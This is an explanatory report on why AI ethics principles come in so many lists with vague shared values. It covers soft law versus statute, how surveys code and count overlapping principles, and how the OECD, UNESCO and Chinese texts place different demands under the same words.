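# AI ethics principles: why there are so many lists, why their values are vague, and attempts at a common set

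## What an AI ethics principle is and how there came to be hundreds of lists

AI ethics principles are general statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence, such as "AI should be transparent" or "AI should not discriminate". Governments, international organisations, companies, universities and charities publish them in lists, often of five to ten items. A developer who ignores a list usually faces no legal penalty. The best-known lists date from 2017 to 2021, but new ones still appear, including one on 4 December 2026. Most lists contain the same few words, including privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. Much of the research on these principles is about whether the people who wrote those words had the same conduct in mind.

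### One value at three levels

In its simplest form, a principle such as privacy is only a heading in a list. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* lists the headings of more than a dozen national and international texts, and most include privacy, as in "privacy protection" for Japan and "privacy and data governance" for the European Union. Such a heading states a *value*, something people consider worth protecting or promoting, but does not specify who must do what.

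A *principle* adds a general instruction. Number 12 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives people the right to "access, manage and control the data they generate". A developer can tell from this roughly what to aim for, but not who has to provide the access, how soon, or whether "data they generate" covers what a company has inferred about someone from their clicks.

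A *requirement* is specific enough that an outsider can check whether a named party has met it. A hypothetical example is that the operator of a chatbot must delete a user's conversations, including backups, within 30 days of the user's request. An auditor could request deletion and check after 30 days whether any of the conversations remain.

Real documents mix the levels. *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) puts eight clauses under the heading of privacy. Under one of them, AI systems should offer people the option to disconnect "at regular intervals", which is nearly a requirement but doesn't specify the interval. In testimony to Canada's Parliament, republished on openparliament.ca, one of the drafters counted 10 principles, 60 sub-principles and 35 policy recommendations in the whole declaration.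 The issuers' own labels don't reliably show the level either. South Korea's earlier guidelines, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission reproduces them, list "protection of privacy" among their "key requirements", although in that form it is a value, with no test that anyone could fail.

### Soft law, statute and technical standards

Nearly all the lists are *soft law*, meaning guidance that a recognized body issues with no legal penalty for ignoring it. One exception is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, which is a treaty. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a survey for a Council of Europe committee, Ienca and Vayena (2020) write that soft-law documents work by persuasion and can influence decisions in practice much as binding rules do.

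A statute differs from an ethics principle in that a legislature passes it and courts enforce it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, makes a similar distinction between its own instruments. Its Decisions bind every member that did not abstain, while its Recommendations are not binding but carry "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them". The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains five principles, is therefore not binding.

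Technical standards are more detailed than principles. In a standard, engineers and firms agree on a specification, such as a test method or a data format, so that products work together or buyers can check them. Compliance is often voluntary, as it is with principles. Ienca and Vayena excluded both legislation and official standards from the soft-law documents they collected, and the OECD asks governments to promote "consensus-driven global technical standards" for AI, which it treats as still to come. The OECD also describes its own Recommendation as the first intergovernmental "standard" on AI, but there it means a benchmark for conduct, not a specification that a laboratory could test a product against.

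Soft law can lead to binding law. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines were as non-binding as its AI principles are now, but the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-policy blog, traces many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia back to them. Statutes can also lead to soft law. South Korea's science ministry drew up its 2026 principles under Article 27 of the country's AI Basic Act but issued them as a voluntary norm, as 정 (2026) reported for a Seoul technology newspaper in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*. A Korean company may therefore have both a law and a list of principles from the same government to consider, but only the law can lead to a fine.

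### From Asilomar to Dumfries House

One of the earliest lists to win a wide following was a set of 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar, California, in early 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the large-scale risks of technology, coordinated the drafting. *Can We Ensure Privacy in the Era of Big Data?* (Conn, 2017) quotes an interview in which Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, described the principles as "a work in progress". In November 2017 the Université de Montréal began work on its declaration, which it published a year later. The process involved some 15 workshops and more than 500 participants. National privacy regulators adopted their own declaration in 2018, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *International declaration highlights privacy issues related to artificial intelligence* (2018).

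Many more lists appeared in 2019. The European Commission's expert group published its guidelines on 8 April, and the OECD adopted its Recommendation on 22 May. Ministers of the G20, the group of major economies, endorsed a set of principles at a meeting on 8 and 9 June (G20, 2019). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also issued the Beijing AI Principles that year, backed by China's science ministry, and the Japanese government issued its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed with its own list in 2021.

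By February 2020, Ienca and Vayena had found 116 soft-law documents on AI, not counting those from intergovernmental bodies. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, cites a Council of Europe listing of 506 AI-related documents as of October 2022. That category is wider than lists of principles.

New lists are still appearing. On 17 July 2026 an action plan on international AI ethics governance was released in Shanghai under the guidance of China's industry ministry, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). South Korea announced its three values and seven principles on 24 August. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, published the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI leaders in Scotland in September.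 According to Constantin's *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they include demands that AI be safe, honest and transparent by design and that people share its benefits and burdens fairly.

There can be hundreds of lists because a list takes little effort to write, no body has the authority to issue the only one, and an organisation that finds an earlier list inadequate can issue another without getting the first withdrawn. Why so many organisations wanted their own depends on what a list does for its issuer.

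### What the issuers want

Some lists are for an organisation's own staff. In *User data rights*, part of its design guidance, IBM tells product teams that "It is your team's responsibility to keep users empowered" and that they should comply with the EU's data protection law and comparable rules elsewhere. The evidence that such documents change what staff do is weak. The Observer Research Foundation reports that a 2018 study of students and technology professionals by McNamara and colleagues found almost no effect on their behaviour.

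Other lists serve as signals. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI policy at Gachon University, read the South Korean principles as a government telling society what it considers important, and pointed out that nobody faces sanctions for departing from them. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) quotes an industry official who called them "things that we obviously need to do anyway". If the official is right, companies need do nothing extra to follow the principles, so one would not expect them to change much.

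A list can also help legislators write a law later. The clearest example is the EU, whose expert group wrote guidelines in 2019. The AI Act of 2024 refers to them in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law without creating duties. Legislators who start from such a text already have a vocabulary, and some of the arguments over it are finished.

Almost since the first lists appeared, people have suspected that companies publish principles to avoid regulation. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, argues that companies use guidelines to suggest to legislators that firms can govern themselves and that "no specific laws are necessary". In Hagendorff's view, membership of an association such as the Partnership on AI, which brought together Amazon, Google, Facebook and others, serves the same purpose, because a company can point to it whenever binding regulation is discussed.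 Ienca and Vayena conclude more mildly that private self-regulation is at particular risk of being used this way because of the conflict of interest. The argument rests on what companies stand to gain, and Hagendorff does not identify a bill that a list of principles stopped. The EU, at least, went on to legislate, though companies may well have hoped their principles would prevent a law.

Researchers and civil-society groups cannot pass laws or instruct staff on this scale, so they write mainly to influence those who can. One of the Montréal drafters' three stated aims was to open a national and international forum for discussion. The lists' contents reflect these different purposes. According to the Observer Research Foundation, public bodies focus on unemployment and economic growth, companies on problems with a technical fix, such as biased algorithms, and non-profit groups on a broader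 range of issues, including misinformation.

A single set of principles can be written for several of these reasons. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the contributors to the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of confidential discussions. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to set out values and limits against which people can judge their choices. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that in the same week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency, which begins in January 2027, to reach a global agreement on AI that leaders would ratify at a summit in Manchester. The principles as written could contribute to that agreement, or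 companies could cite them as a reason not to have one.

### Three forms of fragmentation

*Fragmentation* means that many separately issued lists repeat, differ from or conflict with one another. Repetition, difference and conflict cause different kinds of problems.

Repetition means that the same demand appears in more than one list. The G20 ministers state that they drew their principles from the OECD's, and the five headings match. A California resolution, available on LegiScan, reprints the Asilomar principles. This repetition only adds reading time for developers, but it can mislead anyone who counts documents to see how widely people share a principle, because they will count one decision several times. Copies can also become outdated. The OECD revised its text in 2024, and its second heading now names privacy and the rule of law, while the G20 statement still has the 2019 heading,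 "human-centered values and fairness", which mentions neither.

Lists diverge when they use the same word but require different things. Suppose a social media company builds a page where users can see, correct and delete everything they have ever posted or clicked. The company could reasonably claim to have met the Asilomar principle on personal privacy. On privacy, the Montréal declaration would also require it to let people disconnect, keep personal spaces free of surveillance and not use preference profiles to influence people without their free and informed consent. The company could therefore truthfully say that it respects privacy while meeting only one of the two texts.

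Principles conflict when nobody can meet all their demands at once. The Observer Research Foundation gives the example of guidelines that call for more data, so that a system's training data represents everyone, and the demand that individuals control their own data. A hospital that trains a system to recognise skin disease needs images from patients of every skin colour. If most patients from a small minority use their control to withdraw their images, the hospital cannot both respect their choice and train on a representative set. If enough patients are willing to share their images, it can do both, so whether two principles conflict can depend on the case.

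When two texts diverge without conflicting, it is still possible to satisfy both. The social media company can do this by following the more demanding text, but the hospital faces a conflict and must decide which demand to put first.

A single list would not end conflicts between principles, because principles on the same list can conflict. The Montréal Declaration states that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", but also that it is prudent to restrict access to an algorithm whose misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. The drafters probably intended the second clause as an exception to the first, but they did not write it as one. They also did not rank their principles. The drafter who testified in Canada's Parliament explained that a principle may matter more or less depending on the circumstances, and that privacy, for instance, may count for less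 in medicine.

### Agreement in wording and agreement in content

Two lists agree *in wording* when they name the same value, and *in content* when they call for the same conduct from the same people in the same cases. The OECD and G20 texts of 2019 nearly agree in both. The Asilomar and Montréal lists agree in wording on privacy, but only partly in content.

Ienca and Vayena found that the guidelines they read tend to agree on generic principles but "sharply disagree" over what people should do in practice. Most favour transparency, for example, but don't make clear whether a developer achieves it by publishing source code, by publishing the underlying data or in some other way.

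Lists can also agree in content when their headings differ. The EU's expert group made "human agency and oversight" the first of its seven headings. None of the OECD's five headings mentions oversight, but under the second, on the rule of law and human rights, the OECD calls on those who build and run AI systems to put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". Someone who compared only the headings would wrongly record a disagreement.

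## Overlap: how surveys count shared principles

Researchers use a method called *coding* to find what hundreds of lists have in common. They read each document, record which of a set of themes it contains, and add up the results, usually as a percentage, such as "87% of guidelines mention transparency". People who claim that the lists agree usually rely on these figures, but each figure depends on choices the researchers made before counting.

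### From documents to percentages

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) conducted a systematic survey of AI guidelines that remained the largest for several years, and their procedure is a good example of the method.

No library catalogues AI guidelines, so the team started with four web pages of links, where they found 27 usable documents. They then searched Google for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", logged out and with their browsing history deleted to avoid personalised results. They checked up to 200 results for each phrase and found another 28 documents. References in the documents led them to 17 more, and they found the last 12 during the analysis. They stopped on 23 April 2019 with 84. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a closely related concept in its title or description, express a moral preference for some course of action, and be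 written in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

Researchers then need a codebook, the list of themes to look for. Some write it before they start reading, but Jobin and colleagues built theirs from the documents. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, using 3,457 tags in all, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these 1,180 into 13 categories and merged two of the categories into others with similar meanings, which left 11.

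Counting shared principles takes judgement, mostly about which terms to treat as synonyms. If one company promises "explainable" AI and another promises "interpretable" AI, both count towards transparency. The justice and fairness category included 16 labels, among them equality, diversity, accessibility, redress and the chance to challenge a decision. If a bank's guidelines said only that customers could appeal when software turned down their loan, the bank would count as endorsing justice and fairness without having used either word.

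The coder then marks each theme as present or absent in each document, and a theme's share is the percentage of documents that contain it. No theme appeared in all 84 documents. The most common was transparency, which appeared in 73 (87%), followed by justice and fairness in 68 (81%), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each (71%), and privacy in 47 (56%). The remaining six themes each appeared in fewer than half: beneficence, or doing good (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents were converging on the first five themes, but found that issuers interpreted the same principle in different ways.

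### Three more surveys, 2020 to 2023

In the version of the survey published in 2020, Hagendorff worked alone and coded 22 guidelines, all in English. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 of them (82%), accountability in 17 (77%) and transparency in 16 (73%). An issue counted only if the guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole text was so short that it consisted of brief mentions. This exception was hard to avoid, because Microsoft's principles had 75 words and one document from the IEEE, an engineers' association, had more than 108,000. As a result, a one-word mention in a very short guideline could count as much as a chapter in a long one.

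*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) grouped the principles in 36 documents into eight themes. According to a summary in *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability each in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, and safety and security in 81%. Professional responsibility appeared in 78%, and human control of technology and the promotion of human values each appeared in 69%.

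Corrêa and colleagues coded 200 documents from 37 countries, in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. The documents date from 2014 to 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. The team took most of its material from two existing online collections of 167 and 90 documents, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. Each member read a share of the documents, and then one person reviewed all 200 to apply the same standard throughout. They ended with 17 themes, each of which came up more than ten times and could not fit into another theme without redefining it. The five most frequent were much the same as in the earlier surveys, with the addition of a group that combined reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness (78%).

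Privacy is a useful test of how well the four surveys agree, since it has few synonyms and all of them counted it.

| Survey | Documents | Themes | Share naming privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 | 56% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 22 | 82% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 | 97% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 | about 69% |

The gap between 56% and 82% is too large to put down to wording, and the choice of documents probably explains most of it. Hagendorff picked guidelines that set out to cover the whole of AI ethics, which usually mention privacy, and left out those on a single aspect. Jobin and colleagues took whatever met their criteria, including a German report on automated driving and a white paper on discrimination in machine learning. Their 56% describes a broad mixture of documents, while Hagendorff's 82% describes 22 prominent ones. Neither figure is an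 estimate for AI guidelines in general, because nobody has a complete list from which to draw a random sample.

### How language, merging and sampling move the numbers

Surveys can only count principles in documents their coders can read. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' survey, and no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies. Corrêa and colleagues could read Spanish and Portuguese, and found seven documents from Latin America, but still only one from Africa and one from India. They had 11 from China and 58 from the United States, although China was by then publishing more AI research papers. They also note that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection laws, so Africans had evidently been debating these questions in forms other than guidelines.

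The mix of countries can affect the ranking. Among the Asian documents in the same survey, beneficence and non-maleficence came fifth at 74%, ahead of accountability at 70%. Accountability was in the top five in North America and Europe. If Asia had supplied half of the 200 documents, the worldwide top five might have been different.

The effect of merging two themes is easier to calculate. Jobin and colleagues put explainability under transparency. Hagendorff counted them separately and found transparency in 16 of 22 guidelines and explainability in 10. Had Hagendorff merged them, the combined theme would have covered at least 16 guidelines, if every text on explainability also discussed transparency, and at most all 22. The share for "transparency" could therefore have been anywhere from 73% to 100% without any change to the guidelines.

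The surveys also categorize dignity differently. Jobin and colleagues gave it its own category and found it in 15% of documents. Corrêa and colleagues combined it with human rights, which many more documents mention. Hagendorff's table has no row for dignity, so it doesn't show how many of the 22 guidelines mentioned it. Inclusion is part of justice and fairness in the 2019 survey, but the 2023 survey groups it with diversity, pluralism and accessibility in a separate theme. Comparing the two surveys' fairness figures to find a trend would therefore partly measure the change in where inclusion was counted.

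The documents in a sample may also not be independent of each other. Six of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff counts come from two issuers. Four are annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and two are successive editions of the IEEE document. Hagendorff excluded a book for merely repeating the Asilomar principles, but that rule would be hard to apply throughout because issuers don't always say when they borrow from each other.

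The researchers' purpose can also affect how much overlap they find. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* points out that researchers conducted these surveys to find "common ground" or "minimum requirements" and therefore concentrated on convergence. A researcher looking for common ground has a reason to merge categories that someone looking for disputes might keep separate.

Later papers can also misreport a survey's results. Corrêa and colleagues give Hagendorff's results as 77% for accountability, privacy and justice and 68% for transparency. Hagendorff's preprint reported the first three in 17 of 21 guidelines (81%) and transparency in 15 (71%). Dividing the preprint's counts by the 22 guidelines in the published version gives 77% and 68%. Corrêa and colleagues also list the OECD Recommendation among the documents that Jobin and colleagues studied, but that search ended a month before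 the OECD adopted it. These errors are small, and they could be found only because the original tables were available. Corrêa and colleagues complain, with some justice, that none of the earlier teams released its full dataset. They published their own, including the wording that each document used for each principle.

### Two studies from 2026

All four surveys cover documents from 2022 or earlier. Two studies from 2026 include more recent documents, and their results need some interpretation.

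In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) studied national AI strategies, which are government plans for a country's whole approach to AI, including ethics. They searched for strategies from 205 states and territories, found that 95 countries had one, and coded 74 strategies. They read the strategies once to build a codebook and again to apply it, and recorded the passage that justified each code in a spreadsheet. This is good practice because someone else can check the coding and disagree. They do not state how many people did the coding.

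Of the 74 strategies, 71 supported national AI research and 68 (92%) included "ethical AI use". Respect for human dignity appeared in fewer than 35, and so did diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin take this to mean that governments have adopted the language of ethics without the commitments that would give it substance.

Part of the gap comes from how the codebook is organized. "Ethical AI use" is a broad code containing ten specific codes, including dignity and diversity with inclusion. A strategy that mentioned privacy but not dignity would presumably still count under the broad code. Because a strategy can qualify for the broad code in ten ways, that code will nearly always have a higher count than any one of the ten, so it is fairer to compare codes at the same level. For principles, Faveri and Bhasin write only that privacy, transparency and trust are "consistently present", which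 suggests that dignity appears less often. For goals, they give totals: 56 strategies mention research and development, 49 mention innovation and 23 mention human rights. All three are specific codes, so the codebook's structure cannot explain that difference, and their conclusion looks stronger for human rights than for dignity.

The study covers only strategies available in English. Faveri and Bhasin say they excluded 11 for language, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as being in another language, six of them from Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. They also counted updated strategies separately, so a government that revised its plan but kept its principles would count twice.

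The other study, *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), reviews 54 AI declarations, 45 national and nine from international bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. Its abstract reports "universal adoption" (100%) of societal well-being, fairness, accountability and privacy, but its regional results rule out the natural reading that all 54 declarations name all four. Fairness appeared in 75% of the European declarations and 88% of the Asian ones, and privacy in 50% and 88% respectively.

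The 100% seems to come from a different calculation. The author checked, for each of four regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe), whether more than half of the declarations named a principle. A principle scored 100% if this was true in all four regions, 75% if in three, and 25% if in one. The comparison reports only these values, which fits a count of regions but would be a strange coincidence in a count of 54 documents. Suppose each region had eight declarations and five in each named fairness. Fairness would score 100%, even though only 20 of the 32 declarations (63%) named it.

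Even on this reading, some of the figures do not fit. Privacy appeared in exactly half of the European declarations, not more than half, so it should have scored 75%. Accountability is given as 100% in the abstract and 75% in the discussion. The 75% figure is probably right, since the author mentions elsewhere that African declarations name accountability less often.

The regional percentages rest on very few documents. Nearly all the exact figures for Europe, Asia and the Americas are multiples of one eighth (13%, 38%, 63%, 88%), so each region probably had about eight declarations, and one declaration more or fewer would move a result by 12 or 13 points. The appendix lists 33 national and regional entries, not 45. It also differs from the results in places. According to the results, accountability appears in every Asian declaration, but the appendix entry for South Korea lists safety, innovation,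 inclusivity, international cooperation and human-centred governance.

One researcher did all the coding. The author argues that a second coder was unnecessary because each declaration has a section listing its principles, which the researcher only had to copy out. That is reasonable for the copying, but not for the next step, in which the author grouped labels such as "do no harm", "beneficence" and "resilience and sustainability" under societal or environmental well-being. Someone else might have put "do no harm" under safety. With a second coder, the author could at least have reported how often two people made the same choice.

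### One pair of lists, five scores

A share describes one principle across many documents. To measure how similar two whole lists are, one can use the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of items the lists share by the number of distinct items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 0 when two lists share no items and 1 when they are identical. Two lists of seven items that share two have 12 distinct items between them, so their index is 2/12, or about 0.17.

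The European Union's expert group and the Japanese government each published a list of seven principles in 2019. Two of the European headings are single words, transparency and accountability. The other five combine related values: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; societal and environmental well-being; and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Japan's headings are human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy protection; security; fair competition; innovation; and a combined heading, "fairness, accountability and transparency".

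The two lists share no identically worded headings, so a strict coder would record an index of zero. A more lenient coder could relax the requirement for identical wording step by step.

| Matching rule (each row adds to the one above) | Shared | Distinct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical headings only | 0 | 14 | 0.00 |
| Split Japan's combined heading into three | 2 | 14 | 0.14 |
| Match headings on privacy, and on fairness | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
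| Match security to safety | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Match human-centricity to human agency and oversight | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |

The documents are the same in every row. Splitting the combined heading seems clearly right, since Japan put three values on one line only by an accident of layout. The appendix to *Ethics Without Teeth?* also splits it, giving Japan nine entries. The matches on privacy and fairness are also easy to defend if the aim is to compare the values that each list names. Matching security with safety is harder to defend, because protecting a system from attackers is a different task from making sure that it does not injure anyone, though a hacked car is dangerous on both counts. The last match is the weakest, because the European heading is about people keeping control of AI systems, whereas Corrêa and colleagues found that documents often use "human-centred" as a catch-all for anything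 people value. A score of 0.33 therefore seems the safest of the five, but reporting 0.60 would not break any rule of the method.

Software that matches words would not settle which principles the lists share, because it might pair Japan's "fair competition", which is about rival companies, with the European heading on fairness.

The index also gives a low score when one document covers many more issues than the other, even if it includes all of the other's issues. In Hagendorff's table, the OpenAI Charter covers four issues and the OECD Recommendation covers 12. If all four were among the 12, the two would score only 4/12, or 0.33.

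### Which conclusions the counts support

Several principles can each appear in most documents even if few documents contain all of them. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of 84 documents and justice in 68, so at least 57 documents must have named both (73 + 68 − 84). The counts for the five leading principles don't guarantee that any document named all five, because they add up to 308 and would have to exceed 336 (4 × 84) for that to be certain. Some documents surely did, but the number can't be worked out from the published totals. Anyone proposing those five as a common list would need that number, which would have to come from the coding of each document.

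A low count can be more informative than a high one if the category was broad. In the 2019 survey, solidarity included social security and cohesion but still appeared in only six of 84 documents. Choosing different synonyms would probably not have made it a majority view. The low count could still be a result of the sample, so it would be worth checking whether documents in other languages mention solidarity more often.

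Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons between surveys, because the same codebook applies to every document. In the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues coded, governments named transparency most often (89.5%), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil-society groups fairness (88.2%). Changes over time within that survey are also somewhat informative. Transparency was not among the ten most frequent principles in 2014 but led the list in 2018. However, a different set of organisations was writing guidelines by then, so the change does not necessarily mean that any organisation had changed its views.

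Counting shared principles also doesn't show why documents agree. Faveri and Bhasin found that African countries' strategies closely follow the African Union's regional strategy, and suggest that governments with little capacity of their own used it as a template. They could be right, but governments with similar problems can also reach similar answers independently, and a table of 1s and 0s looks the same in both cases.

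A count of principles also leaves out who is supposed to act on them. A company's instructions to its engineers and a declaration with no stated audience can both be counted as including responsibility. Jobin and colleagues did record the audience of each document. Of the 84 documents, 24 addressed the issuer's own members, staff or sphere of activity, 10 addressed the public sector, five addressed the private sector, and 27 addressed several groups. Thirteen did not specify an audience.

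## Divergence: the same words with different demands

Checking whether lists that agree in wording also agree in content requires reading the clauses under each heading, as Jobin and colleagues did for their 84 documents. They found that issuers differed in how they interpreted a principle, why they thought it important, which issues and people they applied it to, and how they wanted it put into practice.

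### Four differences under one word

Some documents treat autonomy, for example, as the freedom to do something, such as flourish or withdraw consent, while others treat it as freedom from something, such as manipulation or surveillance. A shopping app that lets customers withdraw consent at any time but hurries them with fake countdowns would meet a demand of the first kind and fail one of the second.

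Issuers also give different reasons for the same principle. In the survey by Jobin and colleagues, most calls for transparency aim to reduce harm and improve AI, but some issuers want it for legal reasons, to win trust or to support democracy. The reason can affect how much transparency is enough. One guideline suggested that developers build trust by making sure AI meets public expectations, instead of by making it understandable. A system could meet those expectations without being understandable, but that wouldn't help a defendant who needs to know why a court's software rated them a risk.

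Governments' reasons differ too. The OECD wants trustworthiness to become "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", while UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) links transparency to the right to a fair trial. According to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, China's leadership also worries about what AI could do to social stability and national security.

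The third difference is in scope. Some documents hold developers responsible, others designers, and others "institutions" or "industry". They also differ on who should benefit from AI, from a company's customers to "all sentient creatures".

Fourth, guidelines differ in the methods they propose. For transparency, data protection authorities and non-profit groups mostly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (Ryan and Stahl, 2021) collects the specific instructions in 91 guidelines, 82 of them from the earlier survey. Under transparency, one guideline's instruction is for organisations to reconsider using "black-box" AI at all in health care, criminal justice and welfare. Another's is for them to explain their systems' decisions whenever possible. A hospital with an accurate but opaque diagnostic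 tool might have to give it up under the first guideline, but could keep it under the second.

Palladino, in *The AI ethical network and its implementation*, counted such instructions separately from the principles they fall under. Of 61 documents, 54 named transparency and 50 asked for explainability, but only 23 asked for notice that AI is in use and eight for access to data and code. Accountability appeared in 40 documents, and a way to appeal or obtain a remedy in 21. Palladino concludes that the issuers share a vocabulary but hardly a common framework. The figures don't quite prove disagreement, because an issuer that leaves out a demand may not object to it, and some demands are different ways of achieving the same thing. Issuers also sometimes agree on specific demands, as most did on explainability.

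### Who owes what to whom

The texts of the OECD, UNESCO and the Chinese government are detailed enough to compare clause by clause. China's national AI governance committee issued its norms in September 2021, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has a translation titled *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). AGORA labels the norms "proposed", but their last article puts them into force on publication.

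| Value | Text | Who owes it | What they owe | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | OECD | Those who build or operate AI | Notice of AI use, its capabilities and limits, the factors behind a result where feasible, and the means to challenge it | People who interact with the system or whom it affects |
| | UNESCO | Those who build or operate AI, including public bodies | Notice of AI's part in a decision, reasons, and a member of staff who can correct it | People whom the decision affects |
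| | China's norms | Developers and suppliers | Gradually more auditable systems, notice of AI use, its functions and limits, and an easy way to quit | Users |
| Accountability | OECD | Those who build or operate AI, according to role | Records of data, processes and decisions, and risk management | Whoever makes an inquiry |
| | UNESCO | The same, plus member states | Audits, impact assessments, protection for whistle-blowers, and a person or legal entity who is liable | Mostly unstated, but includes people seeking a remedy |
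| | China's norms | All parties, with humans ultimately liable | Self-discipline, a clear division of responsibilities, and cooperation with liability reviews | Unstated |
| Well-being | OECD | All "stakeholders" | Pursuit of good outcomes, such as less inequality and a protected environment | People and the planet |
| | UNESCO | Everyone in the system's life cycle | A better quality of life, as individuals or groups define it | Human beings |
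| | China's norms | Everyone engaged in AI activities | Priority for public interests, better livelihoods and a greater sense of happiness | Humankind |

Suppose an employer's software rejects a job applicant. Under the OECD text, the employer should tell the applicant about the software, explain the result "where feasible and useful" and provide enough information to challenge it. Under the UNESCO text, if the decision affects the applicant's rights, the employer should also designate an employee who can review and correct it.

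Under the Chinese norms, suppliers should inform "users". The norms define use as buying, consuming and operating AI products, so the user here is most naturally the employer. Another article gives applicants rights over personal information, but no article provides for giving them reasons or a way to challenge the decision. The norms do entitle people to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, a right missing from the OECD's principles. None of the three texts is therefore the strictest on every point, and an employer who wanted to satisfy them all would have to combine their requirements.

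It isn't always clear which heading a demand belongs under. The EU expert group demands that end users have accurate information, so that AI does not manipulate, deceive or coerce them. Ryan and Stahl list this demand under transparency, but it would fit equally well under human agency and oversight, one of the expert group's seven headings.

The line between transparency and accountability is just as unclear. In 2024, the OECD moved its text on traceability (keeping records that let someone reconstruct a result) to accountability. Palladino mapped which demands appear in the same paragraphs and found that auditability grouped with transparency, although the codebook had placed it under accountability. A company that keeps good logs could claim credit under either heading.

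The three accountability clauses differ most in who does the checking. If an engineer finds that a lending system harms some borrowers and the employer ignores the warning, only UNESCO's clause calls for protecting the engineer who takes the matter further. The Chinese norms rely more on self-discipline. They tell organisations not to evade liability reviews but, as CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes, they don't specify enforcement or punishments, so any review would have to come from another law.

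Well-being is the least settled of the three. The OECD gives the duty to pursue it to "stakeholders", a term it defines to include anyone an AI system affects. Read literally, this means that a person refused a loan by a bank's software shares the bank's duty to pursue good outcomes. The OECD can hardly have intended that, and its accountability principle uses the narrower term "AI actors".

Issuers also disagree about what well-being is. *Ethics Without Teeth?* contrasts the Montréal declaration, where well-being is about users' health and living conditions, with an Australian framework that asks for "net benefit", meaning more benefits than costs. Suppose a city uses AI to reroute lorries, which shortens most journeys but brings noise and fumes to one district. The scheme passes the Australian test if the total gain is large enough. The Chinese norms would also tend to favour it because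 they give priority to public interests, though they also protect the legitimate rights of everyone concerned. UNESCO's text rules the scheme out unless the city can prevent the harm, because no "human community should be harmed" in any phase of a system's life. Under the OECD's principle, it would matter whether the district was already poor.

### Legal traditions, issuers and absent drafters

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) traces such differences to philosophy and political history. It compares the EU expert group's seven requirements with eight earlier principles from the Chinese committee. It attributes the European text to an Enlightenment tradition of protecting individuals, including from the state, and the Chinese text to a Confucian tradition in which a competent government guides society towards harmony. The European group "requires processes to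 be transparent", while the Chinese committee wants developers to "continuously improve" transparency.

The contrast fits those two texts better than it fits the others. The OECD, with many European members, hedges its transparency clause with "where feasible and useful" and "consistent with the state of art", while the Chinese norms of 2021 contain flat prohibitions, for example on setting obstacles to users' fair use of AI products. Mild wording can also accompany strict law, as Fung and Etienne themselves note of the bare phrase "respect privacy", which appears alongside some of Asia's most comprehensive data protection rules. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, classes the EU's approach as rights-based, the American as market-driven and the Chinese as state-centred, and finds that Chinese documents emphasise binding legislation most.

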